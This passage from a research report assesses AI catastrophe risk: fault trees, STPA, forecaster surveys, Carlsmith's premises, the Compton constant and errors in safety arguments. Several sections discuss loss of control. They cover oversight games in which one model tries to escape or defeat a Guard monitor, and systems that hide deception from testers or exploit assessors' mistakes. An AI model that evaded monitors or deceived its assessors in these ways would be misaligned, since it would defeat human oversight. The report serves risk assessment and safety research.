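| | Reactor meltdown | Cyberattack using AI | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the steps | Service records for most parts | Some records from before AI, then expert judgement | Tests of weaker models, then expert judgement |
| Data on the outcome | Very few accidents | Many attacks, with unreliable damage figures | None |

Breaking a problem into steps helps most when people have measured the steps but not the outcome, as was the case for reactors in 1975. Cyberattacks are closer to the reverse, because victims often know that an attack happened and roughly what it cost, but not how the attacker carried out each step. For loss of control, an analyst has little evidence about either the steps or the outcome.

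SaferAI argues more convincingly that breaking an estimate into parts lets people check its assumptions. Murray and colleagues tested this on one of their expert reviewers. Without telling him, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. One reviewer and three errors are not much evidence, but nobody could have run the same test on a single figure for total damage. The critic also supported asking experts to explain their estimates, partly because this makes the estimates easier to audit.

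An assessor could ask the same experts for the probability of each step and for the overall probability of catastrophe. If the step probabilities multiply to 1 in a million but the experts put the overall chance at 1 in 1,000, they probably believe that most of the risk comes from scenarios the model leaves out. Everett and Dezfuli combined a spacecraft's probabilistic risk assessment with experts' overall beliefs for much the same reason.

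### What the specialists left unresolved

Jackson and colleagues found that the workshop's participants did not agree on what a sound AI risk model should look like, whether to use fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else, or which method suits which risk. Jackson's group includes people who built SaferAI's models, the Bayesian network and the checklist framework, so their criticisms partly concern their own work.

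Coverage of scenarios matters most for lifting a ban. Any team can model only a few scenarios, so the participants suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound that is already too high can justify keeping a ban, but no lower bound can justify lifting one, because the scenarios left out could contain most of the risk.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that a probability means little when analysts cannot list the events it should cover, which is a more basic problem than missing data. It proposes that one group keep writing detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads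 radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind speed. The paper accepts that some events would remain unimagined however many scenarios were written.

The workshop participants could not settle how to validate a risk model of a catastrophe that has never happened. They suggested testing parts of the model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's estimate. They also recommended checking how much the final answer changes when an uncertain input changes. This check can show that a model is fragile, but not that it is correct.

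Participants agreed more that the field needs several competing models. If the models rank safety measures the same way, a company can choose between the measures even when the models' estimates of total risk differ. A body deciding whether to lift a ban would have less use for a ranking, because it has to judge whether the total risk is low enough. It would also need to know who built the models. Some participants wanted developers to produce at least a basic model and outsiders to challenge it. The paper warns against letting an organisation audit developers that it also sells services to. Outsiders need details to challenge a model well, but a detailed model of an attack could also help an attacker.

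### Looking for hazards without probabilities

Some safety engineers work around the missing numbers by using a method that doesn't need them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what information the controllers get back. For each command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or mistime it, and how that could happen.

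This method can reveal accidents in which every part works as intended. Suppose one program pauses an AI agent whenever it detects suspicious behaviour, and another restarts any task that has stopped. Together they let a suspicious agent carry on. A fault tree built from the two programs' failure rates would miss this, because neither program has failed.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI by compiling prompts about how each part of a control loop can go wrong. They tried it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online chats. Their analysis covers a simple setup with one controller, and they have not yet fully extended it to groups of AI agents or to systems that improve themselves. They call its use on superintelligence an open question on which there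 is no evidence so far.

A body deciding whether to lift a ban could not use STPA to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. STPA could still add scenarios that a PRA had missed, and a developer can fix the restarting program without knowing how often it would have caused trouble. But the analyst has to draw the diagram correctly. If an AI system found a route out of its computer that was not in the diagram, the analysis would not have covered it.

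### The missing model of loss of control

None of this work fully models loss of control. Wisakanto and colleagues give an AI that disempowers humanity as an example of their most severe band, but do not estimate how likely it is. SaferAI intends to model loss of control after it has modelled the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it says its approach to loss of control is very different and more qualitative.

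Cyberattack models can use two kinds of information that a model of loss of control would lack. Criminals attacked companies long before they had AI, so SaferAI could start from the risk without AI and estimate how much AI adds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline. Security researchers have also built MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take, and Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for loss of control.

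A modeller could still write an equation that multiplies the chance that a system would try to take control by the chance that it could defeat its safeguards if it tried. Both are hard to estimate, and they are linked, because a system that judges its chances well will try only when it expects to succeed. At present, most of the inputs would have to come from expert opinion.

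## Can expert forecasts supply the missing number?

A body deciding whether to lift a ban could not rely on expert forecasts for this number. Since 2022, groups of forecasters have put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster this century anywhere from 0.12% to 25%, depending mainly on who answered. Their past accuracy does not show which group is right. Nearly all of these forecasts are also about AI in general, while the body would need one for a particular system.

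### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. He breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

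| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
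| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

A ban-lifting body considering a finished system could take the first two premises as given. Dividing 5.1% by 52% leaves about 10%.

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Their median was 9.15%, according to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. Some reviewers gave no overall figure because they were reluctant to accept his six steps.

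### Chains that are too long or too short

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the final estimate too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for a step can't get more than about 35% from ten steps or 12% from twenty, even if the outcome is almost certain.

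People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI systems had seized enough power to do $1 trillion of damage, many safeguards would have failed, and total loss of control should seem much more likely than it does today. A forecaster who doesn't make that adjustment will set the fifth probability too low. Finally, a catastrophe could skip a step, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith acknowledged all three problems and would add a percentage point or two for routes outside his premises. Nate Soares considered 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

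The opposite objection is that the chain omits ways of escaping catastrophe. Each probability should account for everything that could stop the process at that step, but a forecaster can account only for what comes to mind. If Carlsmith had overlooked two independent safeguards that would each prevent half of the remaining catastrophes, his 5% should have been about 1.3%. He shared some of this doubt, since he thought such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

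Other critics question the arguments for particular premises. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that people cite as evidence that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If he is right, the third and fourth premises lose some support.

Forecasters can test themselves for these biases by reversing the argument and estimating the chance of survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if four things go right, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 41%, so the chance of catastrophe is 59%. In this version, reluctance to use probabilities near 100% makes the risk look higher. If the same forecaster got a 5% chance of catastrophe from the original argument, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

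### What uncertainty about the steps does

Froolow, a health economist, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that people who multiply single best guesses misunderstand their own uncertainty. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk how probable they found a version of Carlsmith's premises, assuming that somebody invents human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

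Froolow then simulated 5,000 forecasts, drawing the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, a kind of average that low values pull down strongly, was 1.6%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half of the experts estimate a 10% probability and half estimate 90%.

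| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Three of the four combinations give 9% or less, but the ordinary average is 25%. If all four are equally likely to describe the real world, that average is the chance of catastrophe, and a body making a single decision should use it. The lower figure describes a typical forecast. When Froolow posted the essay on a forum, some readers defended the geometric mean as a good way to combine forecasts from equally well-informed people, a rule that the philosopher Toby Ord and others had disputed. Even if the rule is good for combining people's forecasts, it may not be right for averaging over possible worlds.

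The simulation also treats the steps as unrelated. If the experts who say 10% for one step also say 10% for the other, only the first and last rows of the example remain, and the average rises to 41%. Froolow acknowledged that the method fails when the steps are linked.

The essay is more useful for identifying which step matters most. Low-risk and high-risk forecasts differed most on whether a misbehaving AI could go on to disempower everyone. Self-described experts gave this step a probability of 76%, compared with 57% among all respondents. If the body deciding whether to lift a ban has money for research, it might study this step first.

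### Tournaments, surveys and panels

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI and other global threats. It rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The 29 AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

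The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The first figure is about 170 times the second. Months of discussion did not close the gap, although the two groups agreed on many nearer-term questions about AI.

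The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in January 2024. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. Most of the about 20,000 people invited did not take part either, and those who did may have been more worried than average.

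AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about such outcomes in four different ways and got similar answers, with a median of 10% for one version and 5% for the others. But wording can change answers far more than that. Members of the public have given a median of 5% when asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and shown different examples.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since 2025. In May and June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical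 tasks in the rapid one.

| Date | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5%, or 10% in one version |
| February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
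| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the closest of these to a world with superintelligence. But its 10% leaves out a loss of control in which few people die, and it includes disasters that humanity survives. The table is not evidence that experts have become more worried since 2022, because the events and the forecasters differ from row to row.

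The same panel shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. In spring 2026, nine months after first estimating how much AI would matter by 2040, panellists answered the question again, and both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates. They also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

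Long-range questions are also hard to word. Nobody can check the answers yet, so LEAP sometimes asks panellists to predict what other panellists will eventually say. The institute first reported some of these predictions as probabilities of the events themselves, and later corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

### Checking the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%,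 and experts 24.6%.

The evidence for trusting the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38% is weak. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, although the median of everyone's forecasts did somewhat better. Most importantly, people who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

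Ordinary scoring is also a poor test of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. These overestimates would add a total of about 0.01 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, the squared-error measure described earlier. Giving 60% to a single event with a true chance of 50% would add the same amount. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record while being wrong by a factor of 100 about the probability of every rare disaster.

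### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often start with how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, a group of similar past events, and then adjust that rate. Freitas-Groff tried this for AI more capable than humans in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The results below are weighted averages over a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Another species dies out | 6.7% |
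| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Humans die out | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | An incident kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | Humans die out | 0.005% |

Depending on how he combined the classes, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,000-fold difference.

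The estimate also depends on which inventions are included in the class. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical prior under which n harmless inventions imply a risk of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next one. The risk is about 6% if 7 earlier inventions count as threatening, and about 0.6% if 80 do. The record would show no extinctions however dangerous those inventions were, because nobody would have survived to record one.

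Critics say that this method ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side countering the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts that the method cannot settle the argument, but thinks it shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. In his results, the most worrying figures come from what humans have done to other animals. Anyone who finds that comparison misleading has good reason to start with a lower estimate.

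### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had himself calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

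Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusing nitrogen could release it, so the reaction would die out. This gave them a safety margin but no probability. In a 1959 interview, Compton reportedly said he had approved the test after calculating the odds of ignition at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, gives the figure as less than 3 in 100,000, about 90 times higher, and calls the story apocryphal.

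The physicists had equations for the energy. Engels and colleagues had none for AI, so they had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from defeating its oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If Houdini's score in a game is E_H and Guard's is E_G, then:

chance that Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11. Engels and colleagues measured how these scores rose with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking called Chatbot Arena. They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall probability. The table shows that probability when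 the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Guard's task | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | 90.6% |

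The paper gives no overall figure of 90%. Tegmark's number is presumably the failure rate in the last two games. The result for Debate is hardly more encouraging, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

The 90% chance of losing control follows from these games only if the gap is 400 points, the trends continue for much stronger models, and failures at successive steps are independent. The games must also resemble real oversight. In Wargames, a third model told the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and Engels and colleagues caution that playing a game about escape is very different from escaping. The researchers also instructed the AI to try to escape, so the 90% figure applies only to a system that tries. If a real system had only a 10% chance of trying, the same failure rate would imply a 9% chance of losing control.

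Some of these assumptions may be too optimistic. A superintelligence might be far more than 400 points ahead, and the success rates fall as the gap grows. The paper presents its results as a first step and recommends more realistic tests. For now, the results are better evidence about which kinds of oversight favour the overseer than about the probability of catastrophe.

### Whether policy should use such numbers

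Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on these forecasts. An insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and an astronomer can use physics to help estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no comparable set of past events for AI extinction and no theory from which to calculate its probability, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on. They doubted that anyone could measure a forecaster's skill at judging such rare events. They also suspected that the published estimates were too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

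They also argued on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on private judgement does not provide any. They preferred policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

One reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act on a view of the risk. Carlsmith used numbers for this reason, and because readers can disagree more precisely with "40%" than with "significant risk". These are good reasons for forecasters to publish their numbers, but they don't show that the numbers are accurate.

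Another reply is that rough numbers are enough for some decisions. If an organization wanted the risk to be below 1 in a million, it would not need to choose between 20% and 0.12%, since even the lower figure is 1,200 times that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both groups may be overestimating a tiny risk, and the forecasters' records can't rule that out.

The practical effect of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on who bears the burden of proof. They were mainly concerned with governments imposing restrictions. If a ban is already in force, unreliable forecasts are a reason to keep it when developers must show that a system is safe, but a reason to lift it when the government must keep justifying the ban. A more accurate forecast would not settle who should bear the burden.

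### The risk from one system

A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 covers the risk from every AI system that anyone might build, including those of the most careless developers. A particular system under strict safeguards could account for very little of that risk, or for most of it if it were the first system able to take control.

The forecasts also include guesses about what governments will do. In 2026, the median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters may give a low chance of catastrophe because they expect regulators to stop dangerous systems. A regulator that relied on their forecast to approve such a system would remove the reason the forecast was low.

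A body deciding whether to lift a ban could instead show a panel the test results, safeguards and planned uses of the system under review, and ask how likely a catastrophe would be with and without permission. The answers would at least concern the event the body needs to assess, and the panellists could identify the evidence that influenced their estimates. None of the surveys described here asked such a question, though SaferAI's questions to cybersecurity experts were similarly specific.

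## What if the reasoning behind a small estimate is wrong?

When an estimate is very small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it can be far larger than the estimate itself. Suppose a developer carefully calculates that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion and submits that figure to the body deciding whether to lift a ban. The figure holds only if the calculation is sound, and even very good scientists make serious mistakes much more often than 1 time in a billion. Most of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the developer has made a mistake.

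*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expresses this as a formula and applies it to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that started up the same year.

### Adding the risk from a flawed argument

An argument is either sound or flawed, and a catastrophe could happen in either case. The total risk is the sum of the two possibilities:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

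In standard notation, where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The developer's calculation supplies only P(X | A). In Ord and colleagues' example this is 1 in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe:

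(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the developer's figure. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 99.9% of it. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, or even zero, the total would still be about 1 in a million. If the developer instead multiplied the estimate by a margin for omitted scenarios, as NASA's analysts proposed, the total would fall with the estimate, because the amount added by the margin would shrink too.

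The formula makes little difference to an estimate of 10%. For an estimate of 1 in a billion, the result depends almost entirely on the other two numbers:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total, if a flaw means a 1-in-1,000 risk | Total, if a flaw means a 1-in-10 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

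Superintelligence is probably closer to the right-hand column. If an argument that a system is safe turned out to be wrong, assessors would have to fall back on more general views about the danger of such systems, and many experts' general forecasts are around 10%. Unlike particles in a collider, a hostile system could also search for mistakes in its assessors' reasoning and exploit them.

### How often arguments are wrong

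Ord and colleagues looked at retractions for evidence of how often scientists make serious errors. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. But only 62% of retractions in one sample were due to unintentional errors, and physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

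People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff make mistakes in roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though lives depend on them. A check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Most such errors would not reverse a conclusion that a system is safe, so 11% is too high to use in the formula. But these error rates make it hard to defend putting the chance of a flaw in a long and novel argument as low as 1 in a million.

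Safety engineers have reached a similar view from failures in their own field. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments made before operation that were badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are extremely improbable are "so often wrong".

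Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and an error in any of them can invalidate it. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, given that the others are, the chance that all three are adequate is about 99.7%.

A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one program supplied figures in imperial units to another that expected metric ones. The physicist Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

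AI developers have already relied on at least one false assumption, that Anthropic's models had no internet access during its cybersecurity tests. Any safety argument that depended on that assumption would have failed, however careful the rest of the calculation was.

### The Castle Bravo test

The United States tested a new type of hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, but its designers had expected 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 4 to 8, according to Ord and colleagues.

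About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers were counting on. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do almost nothing. But in the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which added to the fusion reaction. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to the fuel's unexpected contribution, although the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the full explanation remains classified.

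The fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Castle Bravo* (2013). It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

Ord and colleagues consider this a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant physics well and knew that the stakes were high, but they left out one reaction. Their stated range was wrong because it covered only the reactions they had included. A single case can't show how often such errors happen, but it shows that expertise and high stakes are not enough to prevent them.

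### Colliders and cosmic rays

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. Arnon Dar and colleagues used this kind of evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

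The argument that the collider was safe had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. An error would not necessarily mean that the collider was dangerous, so the 0.3% has to be multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a larger danger.

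The LHC raised a different worry, that it might create microscopic black holes that would consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered it with several layers of argument. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago. Both have survived, so black holes of that kind must be harmless.

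That left black holes that neither evaporated nor kept their charge. Those made by cosmic rays could fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. The risk depended on the distance at which gravity begins to behave normally. If it was less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to seriously damage the Earth. If it was more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. These ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

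Like the physicists who studied the Trinity bomb, Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. But Mangano later spoke of a probability of less than 1 in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were 1 in a million, and the risk given a flaw were also 1 in a million, the total risk from this possibility would be 1 in a trillion, which is 10^28 times higher than Mangano's figure.

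Collisions like those in a collider were happening in nature long before physicists built one. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) could therefore again use white dwarfs and neutron stars as evidence when they examined a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. Assessors of a superintelligence have no comparable evidence, because no natural process has produced superintelligences for them to observe.

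### What a further argument can add

Several arguments that a system is safe are more reliable together than one alone, because the conclusion loses its support only if all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

Suppose both arguments rely on an assumption that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false. If it is false, both arguments fail, just as the two diesel generators both fail when their common fuel supply does. The chance that both arguments fail is then at least 1 in 10,000, about 100 times higher. A third argument that relied on the same assumption could not bring the chance below 1 in 10,000.

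Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare supporting a claim with several arguments to running several versions of the same program. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions often failed on the same inputs. Experts who trained in the same field may likewise overlook the same possibility.

Giddings and Mangano give two arguments for safety that are better than independent, because if the first fails, the second is more likely to hold. The first is that black holes would evaporate. The second is that if black holes keep their charge, the survival of the Earth and the Sun is evidence that they are harmless. A black hole would lose its charge by a quantum process that depends on much the same principles as evaporation. If those principles were wrong, black holes might not evaporate, but they would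 probably keep their charge.

An AI developer might offer three arguments that a system is safe: it passed its tests, an inspection of its internal activity found no sign of deception, and its containment would hold even if it turned hostile. The first two could both fail if the system knew how to hide its intentions from testers and inspectors. The third does not depend on the system being honest, so it adds more protection. But all three could fail if the system had abilities its assessors had not imagined.

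Researchers have begun to estimate confidence in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for individual claims, particularly those about the future. Reaching it for a whole argument that needs every claim to be true would be harder still. With 20 independent claims, each 99% likely, the chance that all are true is only 82%. The paper suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might increase confidence in it.

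Ord and colleagues recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations and develop their own models. They also suggest that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it objectively, and that each team criticise the other's work. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several powers of ten. A reduction that large seems plausible for arithmetic errors, but less so for a false assumption that everyone in the field shares.

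A record of safe operation would also reduce the risk from a flawed argument, as Strigini (2023) points out, but the first superintelligence would have no such record.

### Is the correction only a guess?

Critics can object that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument for a system's safety were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of human extinction on similar grounds. Ord and colleagues accept that the probability of catastrophe given a faulty argument is very hard to estimate. But leaving it out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is also a guess.

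Ord and colleagues also reverse the calculation, asking how small the risk would have to be for a project to be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and a disaster followed had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good reason to be confident that it was, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle the question.

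That conclusion may overstate the risk from the LHC. Even if the paper contained a mistake, a disaster still required the collider to produce black holes, which most physicists thought unlikely, and those black holes to be stable, which they thought close to impossible. These are reasons to put the risk given a flaw well below 0.15%. An assessor would need similar reasons for a superintelligence, and at least some would have to come from outside the argument that might be flawed.

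Greater uncertainty could lower the risk instead of raising it, which is a fair objection when the estimate is 30%. But when the estimate is 1 in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so uncertainty is more likely to raise it.

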